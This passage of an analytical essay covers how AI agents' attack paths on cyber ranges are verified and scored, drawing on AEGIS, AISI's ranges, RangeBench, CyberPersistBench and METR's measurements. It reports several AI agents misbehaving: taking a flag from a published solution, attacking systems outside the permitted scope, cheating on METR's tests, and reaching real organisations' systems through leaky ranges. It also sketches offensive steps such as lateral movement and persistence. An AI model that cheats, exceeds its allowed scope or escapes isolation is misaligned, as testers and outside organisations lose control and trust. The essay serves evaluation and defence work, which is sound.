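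On an attack path, working out a flag by reasoning would be a false success, because the agent hasn't gained the foothold it needs for the next step. The same approach may be a good solution to a standalone puzzle.

In one of the unsupported cases, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the challenge organisers' public repository and took the flag from the published solution. A fresh random flag would have prevented this. But agents remembered or looked up only 17 of the unsupported flags, while 151 came from challenges that exposed the flag to an agent that hadn't attacked anything. A new flag in the same place would be just as exposed, so for these benchmarks the flag's location mattered far more than its freshness. *Mako* also addresses this problem by using challenges in which no file or page reveals the flag without a complete exploit.

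Those percentages come from separate challenges and probably don't carry over to a network, but the same problem can arise there, and in more places. If the invented company's flag is in a document on the account server and an old backup of that document is on the file server, the agent can submit the right flag without reaching the account server.

### A file written with the right privilege

AEGIS checks for a change to the target machine instead of a secret taken from it. Tung and colleagues use this check when they test exploits one at a time. When the agent classifies an exploit as successful, it writes a file on the target. AEGIS then looks for the file using PowerCLI, a tool for managing VMware's virtual machines. PowerCLI works through the virtualisation layer, the software that runs the range's machines, so the result doesn't depend on anything in the agent's terminal.

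The file's location depends on what the exploit is supposed to achieve:

- If the exploit should let an attacker run commands on the machine, the file goes in a folder that an ordinary account can write to.
- If it should turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, the file goes somewhere that normally only an administrator can write, such as the administrator's home folder on Linux.

The check is strong because the operating system enforces these permissions. An agent without administrator rights can't create the second kind of file, even if it has wrongly concluded that it has those rights. If the file is there, the agent had that level of control over that machine when it wrote it.

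The file can appear even if the exploit didn't work. The agent might have got in by guessing a weak administrator password, for example. The file could also be left over from an earlier attempt, unless the tester deletes it or uses a new name each time. The check also misses a working exploit if the agent gives up before writing the file. It is less suited to exploits that extract passwords, because extracting a password from a machine doesn't necessarily let an attacker write files there. AEGIS accepts these exploits as well as those that run commands, but Tung and colleagues give file locations only for gaining control of a machine and for raising an account's privileges.

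Control of a machine may not be the objective of the exercise either. If the scenario is about stealing personnel records, a file on the server shows that the attacker could probably have taken them. To show that the attacker did take them, the tester has to check that a copy arrived on the attacker's machine and matches the original. Once AEGIS has reached its goal, it carries out this last part of an attack separately, following an operator's instructions. The file on the server also records only one success, so it doesn't show whether the exploit would work again after the organisers reset the range.

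The evidence that a whole path works is weaker than the evidence for its individual exploits. Tung and colleagues describe the file check only for exploits tested in isolation. When AEGIS chains exploits together, a language model reads the terminals and records which machine and account each one is using. The agent runs simple commands that print the machine's name and the current account, and AEGIS treats unclear output as a failure. This output is better evidence than the agent's own claim of success because it comes from the target machine, but a model still has to interpret it and could confuse two terminals. The search may end when the record shows that AEGIS has reached the goal, though Tung and colleagues say operators often stop it when they see a path they like.

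Checking for the file after every step of a chained run would be an easy improvement. Each exploit takes 10 to 20 minutes to run, so the check would add very little time. The organisers would only have to leave it out on the day of the exercise, since the blue teams would otherwise find the files.

### Language models as judges

Some requirements are hard to check by looking for a file or a flag, such as whether the attacker removed its tools afterwards without damaging anything. A language model can read the log and decide whether these were met. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell and Harley, 2025) splits a penetration test into smaller requirements until each is a yes-or-no question, and gives the judging model tools for searching the log. Models that were better at using tools agreed more closely with human experts. Weaker, cheaper models could also judge the work of stronger ones, which suggests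 that checking an attack may be easier than carrying one out.

A judge's reliability depends on the question it is asked. Milner and colleagues used judges from two model families, and security researchers then re-examined 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the log showed no attack. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a weaker result on a different task, judging safety risks from records of agents' actions, where the best model was right in 74.42% of 569 cases.

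*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, relied on a judge to measure lateral movement in two scenarios on a Windows network with Active Directory. In the first, which has nine tasks, the attacker starts with a foothold on a workstation, obtains an administrator's credentials, uses them to read a protected file on another machine, and cleans up. The second has ten tasks and more machines to get through. The attacker starts on a server that staff use to reach other machines, recovers a password from a locked archive, reuses it, and takes control of the domain through a badly protected shared folder.

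The agents worked in three modes. In the first, they received an expert's plan with a fixed list of tasks and the evidence each one required. In the second, they broke the objective into tasks and set the success criteria themselves. In the third, which was fully autonomous, they received only the objective and what they could see from the foothold, so they had to map the network as well as plan the tasks. After each attempt at a task, the judge compared the output with the criteria and returned "met" or "unmet" with a reason.

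| Scenario and mode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, expert's plan | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| First, own plan | 10/20 | 19/20 | 6/13 | 5/9 | 2/10 |
| First, autonomous | 16/20 | 5/20 | 2/10 | 4/11 | – |
| Second, expert's plan | 6/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | – |
| Second, own plan | 4/20 | 8/20 | 2/15 | 2/11 | – |
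| Second, autonomous | 10/20 | 7/20 | 3/16 | 3/11 | – |

Each figure in the table is the best of several runs, so it may overstate what to expect from a single attempt. An expert's plan clearly helped in the first scenario, where three models completed all nine tasks, but no model completed the second scenario.

Comparisons between modes are much less reliable, because outside the expert-planned rows every agent wrote its own task list. An agent that splits one easy step into five small tasks raises its score without getting any further. Sonnet completed 16 of 20 tasks, but the four it missed included obtaining the administrator's credentials and reaching the final target.

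A more serious weakness is that Mamun and colleagues used the same model as the agent and the judge in each run, so the judge may misread an output in the same way the agent did. They did this to keep differences between models from confusing the comparison. For runs with an expert's plan, they compared every verdict with the log by hand and confirmed that it fitted the task's criteria. The other 17 of the 26 results in the table had no human check, and in those runs the same model had also written the tasks.

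Mamun and colleagues say the judge is prone both to rejecting real successes and to accepting insufficient evidence, but they don't give an error rate. They have published the complete logs, so other researchers could check the judge's decisions.

### When the agent takes another route

In one run, Opus completed all its tasks except obtaining the administrator's credentials, but it still read the protected file by another route. Mamun and colleagues record this run as 19 out of 20 in one table and as 100%, with an asterisk, in another.

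So a fixed task list can penalise a valid alternative. In the expert's list for the first scenario, two of the nine tasks are to download and run a particular tool for extracting passwords, and two more are to clean up after reading the file. An agent that got the credentials another way, read the file and didn't clean up could score 5 out of 9, while one that completed the first six tasks but never read the file would score 6.

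Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to know. In a test of how well an agent attacks, the goal should have its own verifier, and the list should describe what the attacker has gained ("holds an administrator's credentials") instead of the tool it used. But if organisers are checking a runbook, they need the planned path to work, because the blue teams will train on its traces. An agent that reaches the goal another way has shown that the network has another path, but it hasn't confirmed the planned one.

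### Forbidden routes

Some alternative attack paths break the rules, and a verifier that checks only whether the agent reached the goal will pass them. *ScopeBench* (2026) measures how often agents attack systems outside a test's scope, which is the list of systems they are allowed to attack. An automatic check confirmed violations in between 4.4% and 32.2% of the trials that had a scope. That check depends on the flag, so it misses agents that go outside the scope but don't find the flag or choose not to submit it. *ScopeBench* therefore adds a judge that reviews the entire run for any action outside the scope.

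Exercise organisers own the network, so they can also log connections at the firewalls and on the management network, then search those logs for forbidden addresses after each run. This finds violations whether or not the agent reached its goal, and doesn't rely on a model to interpret what happened.

Testers have to decide how to count runs in which the agent reaches the goal by a forbidden route. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, reaching the goal six times by permitted routes and six times by forbidden ones, and failing the other eight times. Its success rate is 30% if forbidden routes count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 43% if the tester excludes those runs.

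The choice can matter far more than that. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Research & Development World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

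| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate a lot, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out. These are software tasks, not attacks on a network, but the same choice arises on a cyber range.

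Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. A tester should at least report how many runs broke the rules, so that readers can work out the score under the other treatments. On a range, testers can often do better by closing the forbidden route and running the test again.

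A path that takes a forbidden route isn't viable for an exercise. The organisers should still look at it, since it may reveal a flaw in the range that they need to fix before the blue teams arrive.

The most important boundary is the one around the range. In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real organisations' systems because the testers had not properly isolated the range from the internet. Isolation also protects the result, since an agent with no internet connection can't download a published solution. But complete isolation makes the test less realistic, because real attackers look things up. Tung and colleagues ran every exploit on isolated exercise infrastructure but gave the agent a web search tool. A tool that only returns search results gives an agent much less access than a general internet connection, although the results could still include the answer.

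## Measuring partial progress along a path

When agents rarely reach the goal, the end-to-end success rate gives a tester little information. An agent that never gets past the first machine and one that fails at the last login both score 0 out of 10. That score is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 31%. So evaluators also measure how far each run got.

Different measures can give different results for the same run. Suppose an agent attacking the invented company exploits the web server, logs in to the file server with the website's password, and then spends the rest of its time trying and failing to become administrator there.

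| Measure | What the tester counts | This run's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end success | Runs that reach the goal | 0 |
| Stage reached | The furthest phase of the attack, such as scanning, first foothold or lateral movement | Lateral movement |
| Steps completed | Steps on the tester's list | 2 of 4 |
| Consecutive machines taken | Machines taken in order from the entry point, without a gap | 2 of 3 |
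| Share of targets reached | Targets taken in any order | 2 of 3 if every machine is a target, 0 of 1 if only the account server is |
| Cost or time to a given point | Money, hours or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) spent before a named event | A figure for the file server, none for the account server |

Whether to count only consecutive steps depends on what the agent is for. An intruder who can't become administrator of the file server never gets to try the last login, so the count stops there. A planner with white-box access can test the last login anyway. It might find that all four steps work except the third. That isn't an attack path yet, but the organisers own the network and could add a weakness that makes the third step work, so they would want to know which steps work as well as how many work in a row.

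### Steps on The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps, but never finished. If only completed attacks counted, Opus 4.6 would score zero like every older model, despite completing half the steps on average.

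The average has its own problem. Ten runs with a mean of 22 steps add up to 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 17.7 each. Very different agents could have the same mean:

| Ten runs | Mean steps | Complete paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three finish, seven average 17.7 steps | 22 | 3 |
| All ten stop at step 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Six finish, four stop at step 7 | 22 | 6 |

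An organiser who needs one working path would much prefer the last of these agents to the one that always stops at step 22. AISI's chart helps by showing the range between the best and worst runs as well as the mean, but a list of where each run stopped would be more useful.

The steps of an attack take a person different amounts of time, so 22 of 32 steps can't be converted directly into about 14 hours of human work. In the invented company, reading the website's settings might take a minute, while getting the file server exploit to work might take a day. Step counts also can't be compared directly between ranges. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Completing one step there raises the percentage more than completing four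 steps does on The Last Ones.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later version from the same model's training, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this is further evidence that it was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so the gap between it and the newer Mythos Preview could also be due to chance.

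According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole 32-step attack on the July chart. As models approach 32 steps, the average number of steps completed no longer distinguishes them, just as end-to-end success did not distinguish the weaker models.

### Tokens, money and hours

Every score on The Last Ones also depends on how long the tester lets the agent continue. AISI stopped its longest runs at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress then. The score of 22 steps therefore applies only to that budget. AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens spent, so readers can compare models at any budget up to the limit.

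Such curves need careful reading because the number of runs averaged can change partway along. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. A bend at that point, which AISI marks with a dashed line, may come from the change in sample rather than from the model.

A model can reach an early step with few tokens and still not get far. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A tester who had measured only the tokens needed to reach step 7 would have ranked it first. AISI adds that the curves can't show whether a run stalls because the model lacks the skill for that particular step or because it can't keep a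 long plan going.

Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in price. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An organiser could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. That could be good value for someone who needs only one complete path, if V4-Pro fails for different reasons each time. If it always gets stuck at the same step, repeated attempts won't help. V4-Pro got less far on average than Sonnet 4.5, so its low price isn't enough to recommend it.

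Time and cost become more important when nobody has planted a route to the goal, because a tester then can't write a checklist of steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results for a range of this kind, which was also harder and had stronger security controls. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has three separate Active Directory forests (groups of domains under common management), for corporate systems, management and research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows machines, which it proves by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password.

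GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time. The success rate therefore separates both Astra models from Sol but not from each other. Time and cost do separate them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these medians:

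| Model | Hours per solved run | Cost per solved run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 | $429 |

Individual runs varied a lot. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Publishing only that run would make the model look about three times faster than its median.

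Medians like these are easy to interpret because the models solved every completed run. When some runs fail, a median over only the successful ones can mislead. An agent that finishes only two of ten runs, in five hours each, would appear faster than one that finishes all ten in 15 hours each. It is fairer to count each failed run as taking longer than the time limit. The first agent's median is then "more than the limit", because most of its runs failed.

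Progress measures also depend on where a run starts. A fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal servers without first taking over the machines on the outside of the network. They still had no login credentials, but they began further along than AISI intended, so the hours and costs don't cover the whole attack. The fault would also have made a count of consecutive machines misleading, because a run that skipped the outer machines would score zero even if it reached the goal. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

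### Machines taken in a row

Jiang and colleagues measured progress in machines instead of steps, on far more networks than AISI has. Their software, RangeFactory, joins single-vulnerability environments into networks. It began with 257 environments. One agent attacked each environment, and a second agent tested what the attacker could then do, such as run commands, read files or connect to further machines. RangeFactory recorded an ability only if it passed a test, and kept 239 environments.

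It then looked for sets of three attacks in which each attack provides what the next one needs, and placed one vulnerable machine in each of three network layers. It ruled out 92.3% of 23,789 proposals, leaving 1,840 candidate networks. An agent with notes on every exploit then tried to attack each candidate from end to end. The 1,148 networks on which the agent succeeded make up a benchmark called RangeBench.

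The compatibility checks ruled out most of the failures in advance. In a separate comparison, the agent could complete 60% of candidates that had passed the checks, but only 4% of random combinations. But the final test rejects some good networks. A different model retried 150 rejected candidates and completed 12. RangeBench is therefore biased towards chains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with help.

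The 1,148 networks contain 287 different chains. Each chain comes in four versions, with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible machines. The extra machines are background and don't change the attack path.

Each of the three vulnerable machines has a hidden objective, and a verifier checks whether the agent achieved them in order. Each run therefore shows how many consecutive machines the agent took, starting from the first. Jiang and colleagues divide this number by three and average it over all runs to get "chain progress". This equals the average of the success rates for taking the first machine, the first two, and all three. For Kimi-K3, that is (73.8% + 64.2% + 55.7%) / 3 = 64.6%. An agent that took the first two machines in every run but never completed a path would score higher, at 66.7%.

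The researchers gave four models one attempt at each network, with at most an hour and 300 turns. With the fullest information, the results were:

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Chain progress | Took the first but not all three, as a share of those that took the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 64.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 51.2% | 34.4% |
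| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 46.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 32.9% | 47.0% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the last column, where 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that took the entry machine failed to take the rest, which they call a sustained-compromise gap. The gap is a good reason not to assume that the whole path will work once an agent has a first foothold. It doesn't show that later machines are harder, because much of it comes from runs having two more machines at which they can fail. Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 73.8% of runs. It took the second in 87.0% of the runs where it had the first, and the third in 86.8% of the runs where it had both, so it failed more often at the entry machine than at either later one.

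The time limit probably contributes too. On the largest networks, the median DeepSeek-V4-Pro run lasted 63.7 minutes, including some overhead that doesn't count towards the limit, so many attempts may have run out of time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the difficulty of later exploits from that of sustaining a long attack would require runs that start from a ready-made foothold.

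What the agent knew at the start made a much larger difference than the choice of measure. These are the end-to-end success rates:

| Information given | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry address and goal | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Also a map of the network | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| Also the target services, their known vulnerabilities and the passwords needed | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

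The map helped a little. The list of services, vulnerabilities and passwords more than doubled every model's success rate. Since the vulnerabilities are public, part of that gain may come from models recalling how to exploit them. Organisers have this information about their own network, so the bottom row is closer to their situation. The agents still didn't have white-box access, because they couldn't log in to the machines.

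The 24.5% to 47.0% range applies only to that bottom row. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues kept for a collection of attack records, when given only the entry address and goal, Kimi-K3 finished 15.1% of its attempts and took one or two machines in another 31.2%. So about two-thirds of the runs that gained a foothold went no further than the second machine, compared with about a quarter when the model had full information. Measuring partial progress is most informative with limited information, because so many runs make some progress without reaching the goal.

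Network size had a smaller effect. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered end-to-end success by around 10 percentage points for every model. Kimi-K3 fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, while its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177 and its median time from 33 to 57 minutes. The background machines mostly added to the agents' effort, which is easier to see in tool calls and time than in the success rate.

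Jiang and colleagues count the 1,148 networks as 287 independent cases because the four versions of each chain share the same attack, which makes these differences less certain. Their deliberately cautious bound makes no assumption about how results vary from chain to chain. It gives a margin of 8 points either way on one model's success rate and 16 points on a difference between two rates. The effect of network size falls within the 16-point margin for all four models, as does the gap between each model and the next one down. The 32-point gap between Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna exceeds it. Each model attempted each network only once, so the bound doesn't measure how much a model's result would change if it attacked the same network again.

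RangeBench's largest networks are about the size of the one at CIDeX 2025, but they are simpler. They run in Linux containers, every path is a single line through three machines, and there are no Windows domains. Success on RangeBench is therefore limited evidence that an agent could get through an Active Directory network to its domain controller.

### One target or all of them

Some attacks have several targets, and a tester has to decide whether reaching one is enough. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can change which agent ranks first. It tests persistence, which means keeping a foothold after someone changes a password or restarts the machine. The researchers give the agent a limited foothold at the start of each test, so the test doesn't measure whether the agent could have broken in.

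In 65 of the tasks, the agent enters through one machine and has to establish itself on others that it can't reach directly. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. For each agent, the table gives the share of tasks in which it acted on at least one target, the share in which it acted on every target, and the share in which it also met all the other requirements, including surviving the disruptions and not damaging the machines' normal work.

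| Model | At least one target | Every target | All requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.7% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 33.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.7% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached at least one target in 44 of 65 tasks (67.7%), compared with 33 (50.8%) for Claude Sonnet 5. But it reached every target in only 15 tasks (23.1%), compared with 22 (33.8%) for Claude Sonnet 5. With so few tasks, this reversal might not appear on another set. Still, a tester comparing these two models would have to decide which measure matters before looking at the results.

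Whether an attack path must include every target depends on how the targets connect. If the attacker needs a password from one machine and a network connection from another, they can't reach the goal with only one of them. If either machine leads to the goal, one is enough, and requiring both would mark a working path as a failure.

Models with similar totals can also have different abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 18. On tasks that ran through central management interfaces, Sol scored 40.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 22.5%. On tasks that required a chain of relay machines, GLM-5.2 scored 46.7% and Sol scored 13.3%. An organiser planning a path through several compartments would care more about the relay result than about the totals, though that result comes from few tasks.

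Chen and colleagues also score each foothold at six levels, in a main set of 203 tasks on single machines. An agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. With the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol's results were:

| Level | What the agent has achieved | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Written valid files for the mechanism | 74.9% |
| 2 | Got the system to register them | 56.2% |
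| 3 | Made the mechanism work under normal conditions | 48.3% |
| 4 | Kept the foothold after losing the original login | 46.3% |
| 5 | Kept it after services restart | 45.8% |
| 6 | Kept it after a reboot or similar reset | 44.8% |

The largest drop in success came between writing the files and getting the system to use them, which a single pass mark at the end would not have shown. A tester who gave credit for well-formed files would therefore overestimate how many footholds worked. Sol's final success rate was 42.4%, slightly below its rate at level 6, because some footholds survived only by disrupting the machine's legitimate services. On 128 tasks where the researchers could switch on security controls, doing so reduced the five models' success rates to between 5.5% and 13.3%.

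Persistence matters in an exercise that lasts several days because blue teams restart machines and change passwords, which can remove an agent's footholds. A step count that never falls can then show nine steps completed when the agent has no foothold left to continue from. Testers can avoid this by recording the footholds held at the end of a run as well as the furthest point reached.

### Tasks, paths and campaigns

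A tester can also vary how much of the attack to examine. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* defines three levels, each containing the one before:

- A task is a single ability, such as adjusting an exploit to fit its target.
- A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, which is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal.
- A campaign is a complete attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty about what will work.

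The levels separate problems that a single score would combine. An agent may be good at individual tasks but unable to put them in order, or able to follow one branch but unable to continue when that branch closes. Irregular therefore records how runs fail as well as how far they get. Its failure categories include choosing the wrong branch, planning towards a dead end, and assuming the system had changed when it had not. Some scenarios add simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to the agent.

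Irregular argues that simpler benchmarks are no longer enough, which is plausible given how quickly models caught up with The Last Ones, though as a commercial evaluator it has an interest in making that argument. *CyScenarioBench* is a working draft without scores. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the three levels give different results in practice. Irregular describes its measurement of errors that build up over a long attack as coarse.

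The distinction between tasks, paths and campaigns is still useful for exercises. Testing one exploit on its target is a task-level test. Checking that a runbook works from start to finish is a path-level test. A campaign-level test would suit organisers who want the agent to find routes they hadn't thought of, or to find an alternative when a blue team closes a route.

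## What a failed attempt shows

Tung and colleagues tried two agents on the CIDeX 2025 network, three times each, and no run got from one machine to a second. They concluded that existing language-model tools "cannot reliably create attack paths" for cyber defence exercises, and built AEGIS for that reason. The six runs are good evidence of where those two agents got stuck in late 2025, but much weaker evidence of what agents in general can't do.

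### Six runs at CIDeX

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) introduced Cochise, one of the two agents. It divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a tree of tasks and findings, and picks the next task from it. The executor turns that task into commands, reads the results, and tries to correct any command that fails, for up to ten rounds. It then reports back and keeps no memory of the task, so the planner has to pass on whatever information the next task needs.

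The other agent, OpenHands, was then the best open-source agent on TerminalBench, a test of work in a command-line terminal. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had black-box access, starting from the internet-facing part of the network. The runs lasted between 2 and 5.5 hours:

| Stage | Cochise | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (finding machines, services and possible weaknesses) | Achieved in all runs | Achieved in all runs |
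| Initial access (a first foothold) | Failed in all runs | Achieved in all runs |
| Post-exploitation (using the foothold to explore and prepare further steps) | Never attempted | Failed in all runs |
| Lateral movement | Never attempted | Never attempted |

Cochise concentrated on the web server. It found plugins with known flaws, but none of the flaws was exploitable there, and it kept working on weaknesses that could at most reveal information. It also dismissed exploits without trying them because the version numbers didn't match.

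OpenHands got in on all three runs using two published exploits, but its connection to the compromised machine dropped eight times in total. Each time, it repeated the exploit and went back to exploring without setting up a more stable connection. It also searched only one internal subnet for further machines.

Earlier studies most often reported that agents lost track of what they had already found, but both agents here kept track of their findings through a long reconnaissance. Tung and colleagues therefore attributed the failures to poor tactical decisions, such as when to test an exploit and how widely to search.

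### From "didn't" to "can't"

These agents didn't find a path. To conclude from this that existing tools can't reliably find one, a reader has to accept five premises:

- Three runs per agent are enough to show how often it fails.
- The runs lasted long enough.
- The set-up gave the agents a fair chance.
- The two agents and their model represent the tools that existed.
- The agents' own decisions caused the failures.

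Tung and colleagues are more careful about this in their limitations section than in their conclusion. They call the study "formative", meaning they used it to find gaps that a new design could fill, not to measure performance rigorously.

Three runs are too few to give more than a rough estimate of a success rate. If an agent completes a path with probability p on each independent run, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. An agent that succeeds half the time would therefore fail all three runs one time in eight. After three failures, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is the p at which (1 − p)³ equals 2.5%, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/3), or about 71%.

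To show that an agent's success rate is below 10%, a tester needs enough consecutive failures that an agent with a 10% rate would produce them less than 5% of the time. This takes 29 runs, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. The 29-run figure uses a one-sided bound, which suits a tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be. Combining the two agents gives zero successes in six runs and an upper limit of about 46%, but treats two quite different agents as one.

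Organisers who need only one good path may not need an agent that finds one reliably. An agent that finds a path in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of finding at least one path in ten runs, but it would fail all three of its first runs about 34% of the time.

Even the clearest contrast in the study is statistically weak. OpenHands gained initial access in all three of its runs and Cochise in none. By Fisher's exact test, a split this extreme would occur 10% of the time if the two were equally good.

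A few runs can still be enough to describe how an agent behaves. Happe and Cito repeated their test until two runs in a row produced no newly compromised accounts and no new leads (promising openings that Cochise had noted but not yet followed up). They reached this point, which they call saturation, after six runs. By similar reasoning, if Cochise fixates on the same web server in all three runs, a fourth will probably add little to the description of the problem.

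Saturation doesn't show how often anything happens, though, and it can come early by luck. If each run had a 30% chance of turning up something new, two runs in a row would turn up nothing new 49% of the time.

### Runs that ended early

Infrastructure faults ended the runs at CIDeX. A run that stops this way shows that the agent hadn't succeeded by then, but not whether it would have succeeded with more time. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as they do when a patient moves away before a medical trial ends.

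GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every run, but the median run took over 15 hours. If a fault had stopped each run after five and a half hours, most would have looked like failures.

The CIDeX runs also differed in length, so a result of zero out of three is based on less evidence for the later hours than for the earlier ones. All three of an agent's runs cover the first two hours, but perhaps only one covers the fifth. A tester can record how long each run lasted and how far it got, then report success by a given hour among the runs that were still going.

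Tung and colleagues point out that all their runs were longer than the two hours that Happe and Cito, who designed Cochise, allowed. But Cochise needed more than two hours. When Happe and Cito's runs ended, it still had an average of 6.5 leads to follow, which they thought justified a longer limit.

More time wouldn't necessarily have helped at CIDeX. An agent that has repeated the same exploit several times may well keep repeating it, so a loop in the log is better evidence of failure than running out of time. Still, agents do get out of loops. In every one of Happe and Cito's runs, Cochise spent a long stretch reissuing the same task but also took over an account.

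The table's "never attempted" cells need the same care. A tester who reduced the table to pass and fail would report that both agents failed at lateral movement, although neither tried it. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore how models perform in the later phases of an attack.

### A different task for Cochise

Cochise had done much better in its original evaluation. Happe and Cito ran it on A Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network with simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses. OpenAI's o1 was the planner and GPT-4o was the executor. Cochise took over one to three accounts in each of six runs, and five different accounts in all.

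Cochise took over an account in all six runs even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid. Some commands had missing settings and others had badly formatted inputs, but Cochise could often use the error message to correct itself. The contrast with CIDeX is striking, although six successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, and taking over an account is an easier goal than completing a path to a domain controller.

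Almost everything about the test was different, however:

| | Happe and Cito's evaluation | CIDeX 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Five Windows servers in three domains | 46 hosts in four compartments |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Internet-facing subnet |
| Password guessing | Allowed, with Cochise's own lists | Banned |
| Listening to network traffic | Allowed | Banned as too slow |
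| Model | o1 and GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Runs | Six of 2 hours | Three of 2 to 5.5 hours |
| Result | At least one account in every run | No foothold in any run |

The starting point probably matters most. Happe and Cito designed Cochise for "assumed breach" tests, in which the attacker already has a machine on the internal network. At CIDeX it had to break in first, a stage they had skipped in their own evaluation, and it failed to do so. The CIDeX runs therefore never reached the stages they built it for.

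The rules on passwords also ruled out much of what Cochise usually does. In their instructions, Happe and Cito let it try passwords from lists it had made, as long as it avoided locking accounts, and gave it a list of likely usernames. They were impressed that the model linked the usernames to *Game of Thrones* and suggested passwords to match.

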